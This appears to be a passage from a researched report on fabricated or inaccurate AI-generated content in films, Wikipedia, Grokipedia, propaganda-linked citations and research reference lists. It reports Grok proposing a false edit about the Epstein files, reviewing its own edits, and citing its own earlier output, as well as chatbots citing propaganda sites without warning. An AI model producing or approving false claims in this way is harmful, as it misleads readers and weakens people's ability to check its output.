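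This error was in an advertisement, and nobody has suggested that it reached the film. A lawyer checking for defamation would have had little reason to investigate it, since Kael, Sarris and Ebert were dead and being credited with a bad review of *The Godfather* hardly damages a critic's reputation. A marketing assistant could have found the problem by searching the original reviews for each phrase, but Lionsgate needed someone whose job included checking quotes.

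### Prime Video's *Fallout* recap

In November 2025 Amazon began testing AI-made video recaps on Prime Video in the United States. The software picked out important events from earlier seasons and added a computer-generated narrator. Its recap of *Fallout*, a drama based on video games set after a nuclear war, said that the flashbacks took place in the 1950s. Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025) points out that they take place in 2077.

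The recap also misdescribed an important scene. In the show, a character called the Ghoul gives the heroine, Lucy, a choice between staying behind and joining him to look for her father. In the recap, her choice was to die or leave with him, which implied that he would kill her if she refused.

Fans noticed the mistakes, and Amazon removed the video on Friday 12 December, days before the second season began. It then apparently removed all the other recaps, according to Engadget's *Amazon pulls its bad AI video recaps after Fallout fallout*. Amazon did not answer questions from Gizmodo.

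These errors probably had different causes. The pre-war world of *Fallout* has cars, clothes and furniture that look like those of 1950s America, so the software probably inferred the date from the design, as TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault* suggests. A viewer who missed the date on screen might make the same mistake. The death threat is harder to explain this way and looks more like the reworded quotations that AI assistants produced from real BBC articles.

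Amazon had the whole season available, so the recap's errors were not due to a missing source. Someone who knew the series could have found both mistakes by watching the video, which lasted a few minutes. Insurers and lawyers would have had no reason to ask for that check, because fictional characters cannot sue. The errors came to light quickly because the series was popular and thousands of viewers knew the right answers, whereas most lines in a documentary do not have that many viewers who could spot a mistake.

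### The photographs in *What Jennifer Did*

In April 2024, Netflix released *What Jennifer Did*, a documentary about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian woman convicted over a 2010 attack on her parents. Viewers watched more than 26 million hours of it in its first week. About half an hour in, a school friend describes Pan as "bubbly, happy, confident" while pictures of her in a red dress appear on screen. Futurism noticed mangled hands, a very long front tooth and distorted background objects in the pictures, and accused the filmmakers of using AI.

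The executive producer, Jeremy Grimaldi, rejected the accusation, telling the *Toronto Star* that the pictures were "real photos of her" and that the foreground was "exactly her". He said the filmmakers had anonymised the background to protect the person who supplied the photographs. NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the ‘Wild West’ of Generative AI in Documentaries* describes his response as a denial that the filmmakers used AI.

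The statement the press quoted is less definite. The Mary Sue prints a longer version, in which Grimaldi begins by saying that any filmmaker uses tools "like Photoshop", and he does not mention AI. Photoshop has had AI tools that can create parts of a picture since 2023, so a filmmaker who replaced a background in Photoshop may or may not have used AI.

404 Media's *Netflix Doc ‘What Jennifer Did’ Uses AI Images* calls pictures in the documentary "clearly AI-generated" and accuses Netflix of creating a false historical record. Creative Bloq, however, doubts that the filmmakers generated new pictures from an original photograph. SlashFilm's *A Netflix True Crime Doc Used Nightmarish AI Images Of The Killer* suggests that they might have run poor-quality photographs through an AI enhancer, a program that sharpens an image by guessing the missing detail. Enhancers can leave the same kinds of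 faults in hands and teeth as image generators do.

The use of an enhancer best fits the faults and most of what Grimaldi said. An enhancer would have started with real photographs and could have distorted Pan as well as the background, whereas changes to the background alone would not account for a strange tooth or hand. But if it did distort Pan, the foreground would no longer be "exactly her". The original files would probably show whether an enhancer was used. Neither Netflix nor the director had commented when SlashFilm published its article.

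Whether the picture is an enhanced photograph or a newly generated image matters to anyone using the film as a historical source. An enhanced photograph would still show that Pan once stood there in a red dress, though its details would be unreliable. A generated image would be evidence only of what the filmmakers requested. In both cases the friend's description of her could be true, and nobody has shown that a language model wrote any false statement in the film.

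### Rules for AI in documentaries

In the week of Futurism's report, the founders of the Archival Producers Alliance presented draft guidelines for AI in documentaries to other filmmakers. They had started the group in 2023 after noticing that some productions were using AI to make realistic "archive" pictures. The group now has more than 500 members, according to Keogan. The final guidelines came out in September 2024. PetaPixel's *Guidelines Aim to Help Documentary Filmmakers Using Generative AI Tools* (2024) lists their subjects as primary sources, transparency, legal considerations and ethical considerations.

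The Archival Producers Alliance does not oppose AI. Its main concern is that viewers may mistake a synthetic image for a real one, and that the image may then spread to other films, teaching materials and the internet, as its directors explain in PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*. The French translation of its guidelines, *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires*, recommends that editors put a temporary watermark on AI material so that nobody mistakes it for archive footage while cutting the film. It also recommends that the production team keep a cue sheet, like the one filmmakers use for music, recording the prompt, software version, date and reference material for each AI item and the times at which it appears.

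To inform viewers, the Alliance suggests captions, watermarks, a distinctive frame or an explanation from the narrator. It advises against relying only on a notice at the beginning or end, because people often see a clip without the rest of the film. It also advises filmmakers to take particular care when they make a real person appear to say something, alter footage of a real event or create a realistic historical scene that never happened. Even animating a still photograph can mislead, since it suggests that someone filmed the scene.

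Films have differed in how openly they use synthetic voices. According to KQED, the director of *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the late chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, used a synthetic version of Bourdain's voice to read an email he had written, and did not tell viewers. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2025) describes a different approach in *On Top*, whose subject, Jaime, had transitioned since writing the diary entries used in the film. Jaime read the entries aloud, and software recreated the voice Jaime had when writing them. Jaime took part throughout and agreed to the result.

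These rules would not necessarily catch Marsh's invented warning. The Alliance defines generative AI as software that creates images, video, sound or other media, and separates it from AI used for generating ideas or transcription. A researcher who copied a chatbot's answer about the bridge into the narration might see no reason to fill in a cue sheet, because a human narrator would read the false sentence and the film would contain no synthetic picture or voice. The Alliance's rules also exclude minor retouching and restoration, so whether the pictures in *What Jennifer Did* needed a label would depend on how much the changes altered their meaning.

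Some broadcasters' rules apply more widely. The BBC requires a senior editorial figure to take responsibility for the use of AI, including at independent companies that make its programmes. PBS, the American public broadcaster, told producers in a guidance memo that its existing standards, including accuracy, apply to "any generative AI output", which includes text from a chatbot. Netflix's 2025 guidance for production companies deals mostly with copyright, data security, performers' rights and generated material that viewers might mistake for reality. These rules are of little use unless the researcher tells someone where a statement came from or checks it against an original source.

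The Alliance cannot force anyone to follow its guidelines, but insurers might. Patricia Aufderheide, a communications professor who advised the group, had earlier helped write a code for documentary makers on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. According to Squire, that code gave insurers the confidence to cover films that relied on fair use. Cue sheets could become a condition of insurance too, since they show a lawyer which material may raise copyright or likeness problems. The Alliance also warns that some uses of AI could create risks that an E&O policy does not cover, and that lawyers cannot give sound advice about material they don't know about. However, an insurer with these concerns would have little reason to require cue sheets to cover harmless facts in the narration.

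Archives may also need better checks. The Alliance warns that synthetic material has already entered some of them, so archival producers can no longer assume that a picture is genuine just because it came from an archive. According to the University of Reading, the Alliance now leads the Trust in Archives Initiative, which has released tools to help archives deal with AI.

### Why there is no confirmed case in a finished programme

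No commissioned documentary or drama is publicly known to have included a false claim that demonstrably came from a language model. The *Megalopolis* quotations appeared in an advertisement and the *Fallout* errors in a promotional summary, while the dispute over *What Jennifer Did* concerns pictures. News outlets, by contrast, have admitted to publishing a series of AI-generated quotations and articles.

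Better checks may be part of the reason. A documentary usually takes months or years to make, which gives researchers time to find records such as council minutes and editors time to question quotations. Several people ask the producer for evidence, and a producer who cannot supply it may lose the film's insurance or its sale. A missing source is also easier to notice in an annotated script than in an ordinary news draft.

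Errors are harder to find in films than in news articles. Few documentaries list their sources on screen, so viewers who doubt the narration have no links to follow. Speech is harder to search than text, and historical films often quote people who have died and can't dispute the quotes. There are also far fewer documentaries than news stories, and programmes commissioned after chatbots became popular took time to reach the screen. Nieman Lab observed in September 2024 that scandals over AI-written text had pushed many print and digital outlets to publish rules, but that broadcast journalism had not yet faced a similar reckoning.

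How much the lack of known cases proves depends on how often outsiders would notice a fabrication. Suppose that 1,000 documentaries have come out since chatbots became common, that 1% of them contain one, and that someone outside the production exposes each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten would remain undiscovered is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so the absence of cases would be unsurprising. If 10% of the films contained a fabrication, the chance that all 100 would escape notice is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But if outsiders exposed only 1% of fabrications, it would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and even a one-in-ten error rate could easily have gone unseen.

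The detection rate is unknown, but it is probably low for minor historical details. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, conspicuous fabrications about famous people, or about living people who would object, but it is very weak evidence of how common sentences like the one about Marsh are. To measure that, researchers could check the narration of a random sample of recent documentaries by hand, as Russell and colleagues did with newspaper articles. They would also need the production companies' research files to tell a chatbot's inventions from human mistakes.

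## Fabricated material in Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Most Wikipedia edits appear immediately, without an editor or lawyer reviewing them first. Other volunteers may or may not check them afterwards. But the site keeps every earlier version of an article public, so anyone who finds a false sentence can see which account added it and when, which outsiders can seldom do with a newspaper or a film.

### Translations that added errors

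The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) is a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles into other languages. Over three years, 80 translators have published 10,000 articles. A translator chooses an article, has software draft the translation, checks the draft and publishes it.

By early 2026, volunteers had noticed that some of these translations introduced errors. One draft, about the French family La Bourdonnaye, cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer who edits as Chaotic Enby, looked up the page and found nothing about the family, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. Lebleu also checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid relying on examples others had chosen because they were bad. Some had swapped one source for another or added sentences with no source. The article on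 the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

Other volunteers complained of broken formatting, and of translators who did not read through their work or whose English was too poor to spot the errors. In a spreadsheet, OKA told translators to paste the opening of an article into Gemini or ChatGPT and look for improvements, but not to change the content without checking that the chatbot was right. An earlier version of the spreadsheet recommended Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, but OKA switched after its own study found ChatGPT and Claude more accurate.

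The volunteers restricted the project but did not ban it. If an OKA translator receives four justified warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support, another violation leads to a block. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each sentence, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. This matters because checking a bad translation can take longer than producing it.

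Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that "errors absolutely do occur" but that the new restrictions largely match OKA's existing policies. He would prefer the same standards for everyone. In his essay *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), he says that in the most serious case, a translator added material that was not in the original and gave it an irrelevant citation. He thinks the main danger is such additions rather than translation itself. OKA now tells translators to leave out any sentence unless they have checked that a cited source supports it. Alongside the human check, it is testing a second language model that compares each draft with the original.

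Zimmermann also argues that the errors were rare, because volunteers flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for such problems. But volunteers could only flag articles they had checked. If they had looked closely at only 2% of the articles, they could not have flagged more than 2%, however bad the rest were. Lebleu's spot-check avoids this problem but covered only a few articles, so neither figure can be used as an error rate.

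OKA's own study covered 119 articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-written text before publishing it. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5 and 6% of the errors changed the meaning. The study counted only the errors translators caught, so it doesn't measure how many they missed.

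The translators in the study worked 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article. An OKA job listing quoted by 404 Media offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. At 40 hours, that is two to eight hours per article. The articles in the study may have been longer than usual, but a translator at the fast end of that range would have much less time to open the sources. Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota, and that some of the problem cases came from people who had produced unusually large amounts for their hours.

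### Real sources that do not support the sentence

Wiki Education, an American non-profit that trains students and academics to write for Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, the AI-text detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or about 6%, and none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

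Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, fewer than expected. More than two-thirds had what Wikipedia editors call failed verification, meaning that the cited source was real and looked relevant but did not contain the information in the sentence. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed this way.

An editor can often expose an invented source by searching for its title. When a real source is cited for a claim it doesn't contain, the editor has to obtain it and read enough to be sure the claim is missing, which may be slow if the source is a long book or in a language the editor doesn't know. If looking up a title takes one minute and reading the relevant part of a source takes 15, an editor could check 20 citations for invented sources in 20 minutes but would need five hours to check whether the sources support the text. Among the 178 flagged articles,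 searching only for invented sources would have exposed at most about one in ten of those with unsupported claims.

Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found an example in Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. Its article on the Canadian singer Feist stated that her father died in May 2021. The footnote cited a real *Vice* article ranking the 60 best Canadian indie rock songs, which might have seemed a reasonable source to a reader who saw only the footnote. But *Vice* published the ranking in 2017, when her father was still alive, so it could not support the claim. A reader could detect this error from the date alone, but would have had to read the whole article if it had been published in 2022.

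A sentence fails verification when readers cannot confirm it from the cited source, so the date of death could still be correct. An editor who finds such a sentence has to look for another source or delete it. Wiki Education found that cleaning up the articles took far longer than writing them probably had. Staff moved some back to draft pages, cut others to a few lines and proposed several for deletion. Other volunteers removed some of the deletion notices, even from articles that were entirely fabricated.

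The review did not apply the same check to articles that Pangram had cleared, so it does not measure how much more often AI-written sentences fail than human-written ones. The difference is probably large, given how many sentences failed, but people also attach the wrong footnote to a sentence or rewrite a sentence until its source no longer fits.

Wiki Education has since used Pangram to check its participants' edits in near real time, and it emails those whose text is flagged. In autumn 2025, only 5% of participants had text flagged in live articles, while staff had expected 25% based on the earlier trend. When staff find such text, they remove it and ask the writer to quote the passage that supports each claim. Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the flagged share of its students' work, including practice pages as well as live articles, had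 fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just over 10%. The organisation admits that it has no good way to count AI text that Pangram misses, so part of the fall could be due to students disguising it better.

In a handful of cases, Pangram flagged a draft because the participant had copied an AI-written section from an existing Wikipedia article as a starting point. People can therefore copy a chatbot's errors into a new draft without using a chatbot themselves.

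### Wikipedia's rules and the volunteers who apply them

In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned editors from adding text written by AI chatbots. It had already barred AI-generated images and AI use in discussions between editors, and had adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles. The March rule makes exceptions for minor copyediting and for translation, where OKA's errors arose. Wiki Education discourages both uses. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the purpose as protecting a "purely human-written corpus", though the exceptions still allow some AI text.

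Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar ban in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Its rules allow AI translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully. Editors may also use AI to search for sources or proofread their own writing.

Zimmermann objects that a blanket ban rules out careful, openly declared experiments, though he accepts that the cleanup is overwhelming volunteers. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales favors caution. He says newer models fabricate less but the problem remains "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

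A ban cannot stop anyone from pasting in a chatbot's answer, so volunteers have to find the text afterwards. Lebleu helped found their main group for this work, WikiProject AI Cleanup, in 2023. Its members first noticed strange articles that shared stock phrases such as "stands as a testament" and ended with a conclusion, which encyclopedia articles don't normally have. By 2025 such phrases were a less useful guide, and members looked instead for several habits of sentence structure in the same text. They also look for suspicious account behaviour, such as posting five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes, which is faster than anyone can write. These details come from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview in *IEEE Spectrum*. No human read the summary before it was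 published.

Volunteers who suspect AI text can put a warning banner on the article, rewrite it or remove the passage. They can use writing style to decide where to look first, but they still have to open the sources. Wiki Education found that most of the edits it later reversed had seemed acceptable on a quick reading.

### How Grokipedia is written

Wikipedia bans most AI-generated text, while Grokipedia consists almost entirely of it. Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it now has more than six million. He had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised a truthful alternative. On a podcast shortly after the launch, he said his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, research the rest of the internet, and then add, change or delete material.

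Much of Grokipedia was Wikipedia's own text, which Wikipedia's licence allows others to copy with credit. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles in its launch week and compared them with their Wikipedia equivalents. About 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia. Passages in those articles averaged 0.90 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical. Passages in the uncredited articles averaged 0.77, but those articles could also contain direct copies. One, about an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

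Copying an article can spread its errors and remove the references that readers could use to find them. Tuquero found that Grokipedia's article about Monday was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but had none of Wikipedia's 22 references.

Where Grok adds its own research, it can attach true facts to the wrong person. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia articles about himself. One credited him with 19 years in minor league baseball and a short spell managing the Chicago White Sox before he won a Pulitzer Prize. Adair (2026) explains in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grok had merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. The other article was about the right man and was labelled "fact-checked by Grok", but he counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Only seven of them seemed to be entirely invented. Wikipedia's article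 about him had 700 words and no errors.

Adair still thinks Wikipedia could improve. Its article on him emphasised minor events and contained no criticism of his work, while Grok had found details in obscure parts of the internet. He suggests AI could help volunteers fill gaps and add balance, which is close to the research role Wiki Education recommends.

Grokipedia can also repeat false statements made by people. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, found that her original entry accused her former research team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 American election. She explains in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the claim is false and that critics had published it before Grok included it in the entry.

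### Asking the model to correct itself

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. In the early months, a decision typically took about three minutes. Grok also began suggesting changes of its own, and by early 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

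Grok rejects some of its own suggested edits, but it is not an independent checker, because a gap in its information can affect both the suggestion and the decision. On 31 January 2026, a day after the American government released new files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to the article on Musk that the files had never mentioned him, when they had mentioned him several times.

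Grokipedia's entry on Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, described a dispute that never happened. According to the entry, he published an article on 30 July 2020 about a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement, and a writer at *National Review* accused him on 4 August of quoting the agreement selectively. Neither article existed. Savage listed the errors on his blog, and a reader asked Grok to correct the entry using his post. Grok refused, partly because the request was vague and partly because the evidence came from Savage, the subject of the entry.

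That rule is reasonable for most disputes, but an independent source is unlikely to state that an imaginary article was never written. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, Savage (2026) recounts how he then found proof that the story was impossible. The plea agreement dated from 19 August, so nobody could have quoted it in July. The reader tried again with a government press release about the plea, and Grok deleted the accusation. If the invented dates had fallen in September, the press release would not have disproved the story. Savage eventually got most of the other false claims changed or removed.

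Grokipedia stopped acting on suggested edits for about five months in 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April and more than 13,000 suggestions waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the halt and found no changes to the text. The public log was unreliable too. It listed many edits as rejected that it had earlier listed as accepted, although some of them still seemed to be in the articles. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

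### What Grokipedia cites

Triedman and Mantzarlis also compared the two encyclopedias' sources, using a list on which Wikipedia's volunteers rate websites they have often argued about.

| | English Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
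| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The bottom row makes the gap look larger than it is per citation, because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. The list is also Wikipedia's own, rates only 880 sites and leaves most citations on both encyclopedias outside these groups. The paper discloses that Triedman does paid work for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation. However, separate ratings by outside experts gave a similar result. Sites that those experts rated highly received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

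Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia cites more academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found the reverse when it compared articles on the same subjects. In September 2026 data on 200 core topics, Grokipedia's article had a lower share of academic citations than Wikipedia's in 88% of the pairs. The studies counted different things. A ranking of the most-cited websites misses academic sources scattered over many smaller sites, and the full encyclopedia covers many subjects besides the core topics. The paired comparison is the better guide for a reader looking up a major subject.

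All these counts measure which sources the footnotes cite, but not whether those sources support the sentences. The *Vice* ranking showed that a footnote can be worthless even when it cites an established magazine.

*What did Elon change?* also documents Grokipedia articles that cite answers from the Grok chatbot, so Grok's earlier output becomes the source for an article that Grok writes. This is the same citogenesis loop as in the coati article, except that no newspaper has to copy the claim in between.

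### Other chatbots that cite it

The *Guardian* found that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's model in ChatGPT, cited Grokipedia when answering some questions about Iran and the Holocaust. One answer concerned the Iranian government's links to a telecommunications company, and others concerned the British historian Richard Evans, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. DiResta and Robertson report that by March 2026 the web analytics company Ahrefs had found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

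These citations show that one company's model can write a page and another company's model can then offer it to users as a source, without a person ever checking it. They are evidence of retrieval, not of training on Grokipedia. They don't show how many of the answers were wrong, since much of Grokipedia is accurate or copied from Wikipedia.

Musk says Grokipedia will exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". So far, the studies of its sources don't support the claim about accuracy. CJR could not reach xAI for comment on Grok's self-editing. During the halt in corrections, a frequent contributor wrote that someone at xAI had acknowledged his complaint but could not tell him when reviews would resume. DiResta and Robertson still consider many of the articles thorough and well organised, and think an AI-assisted encyclopedia with people involved could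 cover more subjects in greater depth than one without AI.

### The Pravda network

OKA's translators and Wiki Education's students were mostly trying to improve Wikipedia, whereas the Pravda network is a deliberate case of citation laundering. The network consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Its sites look like local or national news services, but they can carry stories from sanctioned Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik. When a Wikipedia footnote cites one of these sites, the story's original source is harder to recognise.

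*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a study by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst that DFRLab published in March 2025, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian pages 580 and English pages 133. Editors added the links faster after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

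DFRLab sees signs of a coordinated effort, such as similar biographies in several languages. But a count of links can't show why each editor added one. Many of the Ukrainian pages documented Russian military losses, an unlikely subject for a Kremlin propagandist to promote. Some editors may have found a useful local report through a search engine without knowing who ran the site. A footnote would still make the network's site look more credible, whatever the editor intended.

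Links to the network also appear in corrections. Users of X can attach explanatory notes to misleading posts, and the researchers found 153 notes that linked to the network, most of them to debunk a claim or point out its Russian connections.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the network's sites. All four directed users to them, and none gave a warning, even when their answers linked to reports that exposed the network. Gemini also repeated an unverified claim that European leaders had rejected a plan for military aid to Ukraine. The test was small, and it does not show that any chatbot got a claim through Wikipedia, because the chatbots could have found the network's sites directly. The systems tested are also old, and newer chatbots usually debunked such stories in the NPR and NewsGuard test.

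The network's claims need not come from AI. In February 2025 its sites promoted the false story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors, including Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie. The story was based on fake videos in the style of the American entertainment programme *E! News*. The network relies heavily on machine translation, and the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, has suggested that some of its articles could be AI-generated. But a false story that a person wrote for RT can spread through the same websites, footnotes and chatbot answers as one that a language model invented.

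## Nonexistent references in the research literature

References in research papers are easier to check than statements in an encyclopedia, where disproving a false sentence can take hours because somebody has to show that an event never happened. Each reference names a work, its authors and a year, and large databases list most academic publications. Researchers can therefore check by computer whether millions of cited works exist and estimate how many references are fabricated, instead of collecting cases that somebody happened to notice.

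Fabricated references usually look plausible. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examine one that a chatbot generated during an experiment. Its first author studies the subject, and the two supposed coauthors have written papers with that person. The journal it names is real, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, begins like others from that journal but leads nowhere.

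### Counting references that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four online archives. Three of the archives host preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles from journals.

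Their program took the title from each reference and looked for a similar one in two large catalogues of academic work. It found a match for 95.1%. Most of the rest were not fabrications. Some were news stories or web pages, which academic catalogues don't list, and the program had misread the titles of others. The researchers used a language model to help remove the non-academic sources and extract the titles again, which left 1.54% without a match. They then looked those up in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work.

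Some real works are so obscure, or so badly cited, that no search finds them. The researchers therefore used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly level in each archive until late 2022, then rose sharply. They treat the excess over the old level as fabricated. Like the similar method epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths, this gives a total without identifying the individual cases.

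| Archive | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of August's total was in peer-reviewed articles in PubMed Central. The researchers extrapolated the PubMed Central figure from a random tenth of the archive's recent papers.

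The estimate would be too high if researchers had also begun citing more obscure works after 2022. But the rise seems linked to AI use. On arXiv, the subfields whose abstracts showed the most signs of AI writing also tended to have the highest rates of fabricated references, and the same was true of individual papers.

Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checked only titles, so it missed references that paired a real title with invented authors. The Google Scholar step also accepted a title if several other papers had already cited it, so a fabricated reference could pass as real once it had spread. Zhao and colleagues think the true total is very likely higher than their estimate.

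### Rates per reference and rates per paper

A rate of 0.39% sounds tiny, but a paper has many references. Suppose that a paper has 40, and that each has a 0.39% chance of being fabricated, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is fabricated is

1 − 0.9961^40 ≈ 0.14

so about 14% of papers would be affected. The real share is probably lower, because fabricated references cluster. An author who pastes in a chatbot's list without checking it may get several at once, while an author who looks up every source gets none. If the average affected paper had three, the same 0.39% would mean that only about 5% of papers were affected.

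*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) examines papers from four conferences on high-performance computing. In the 353 papers from 2025, it identifies 38 references with titles that did not exist, some of them rewordings of real ones. These references were clustered in 13 papers, compared with about 36 if they had been scattered at random. In one paper, more than half of the references had such titles.

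That paper was unusual, though. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. Most affected papers therefore have a few fabrications among many real references, which makes spot checks unreliable. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reader who looks up five at random will miss it seven times out of eight.

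### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, with help from software, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in these were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers, probably because authors who don't check references are careless in other ways too. Even so, 78.8% of all the fabricated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation.

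The researchers also checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. Of the fabricated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after journal editors and reviewers had handled the papers.

The two percentages can't be reliably multiplied to estimate that about two-thirds of fabrications survive both stages. The first comes from arXiv and the second from bioRxiv, which serve different fields, and nobody followed the same papers through both stages. The second figure also leaves out every preprint that never reached a journal in PubMed Central.

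This last omission matters because journals may stop many fabrications by rejecting the papers that contain them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, said his tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. So journals could be keeping out many fabricated references but still missing most of those in the papers they accept. Authors can also send a rejected paper to a less careful journal.

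Most reviewers do not look for nonexistent references. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 researchers about their work as reviewers, and 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. Peer review was designed to judge methods and results, and looking up every source in a paper would add hours to an unpaid job.

### How a nonexistent paper gets its own record

Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in the reference lists of other papers. A fabricated reference can therefore get its own entry, with a title, authors and a count of the papers that cite it, but no text to open. A researcher who doubts the reference may search for the title, find the entry and conclude that the work exists. This is circular reporting, because the researcher treats the search engine as a second source when its entry may come from the same paper the researcher was checking.

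In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report one such entry, "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a paper by three authors at a leading 2024 conference on language processing. The conference published no such paper, and the researchers could find nothing with a similar title. At least two real papers cite the nonexistent one. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become sharply more common since 2024 in references from all four archives.

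Copying then spreads the error. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 73% of researchers said they mostly prepared references with Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 41.5% admitted pasting in reference data without checking it. The same team found 16 conference papers that gave the same wrong title for a real paper about a technique called AugMix. They traced the error to its probable source, the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. This error spread without a chatbot, and a fabricated reference could spread in the same way.

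A record of a paper whose text cannot be found does not prove that AI was involved. Xu and colleagues found that a consistent group of researchers had cited a supposed 2018 paper on hardware security that was not in any database or journal archive. Xu and colleagues suggest it may have been an internal document that outsiders cannot see.

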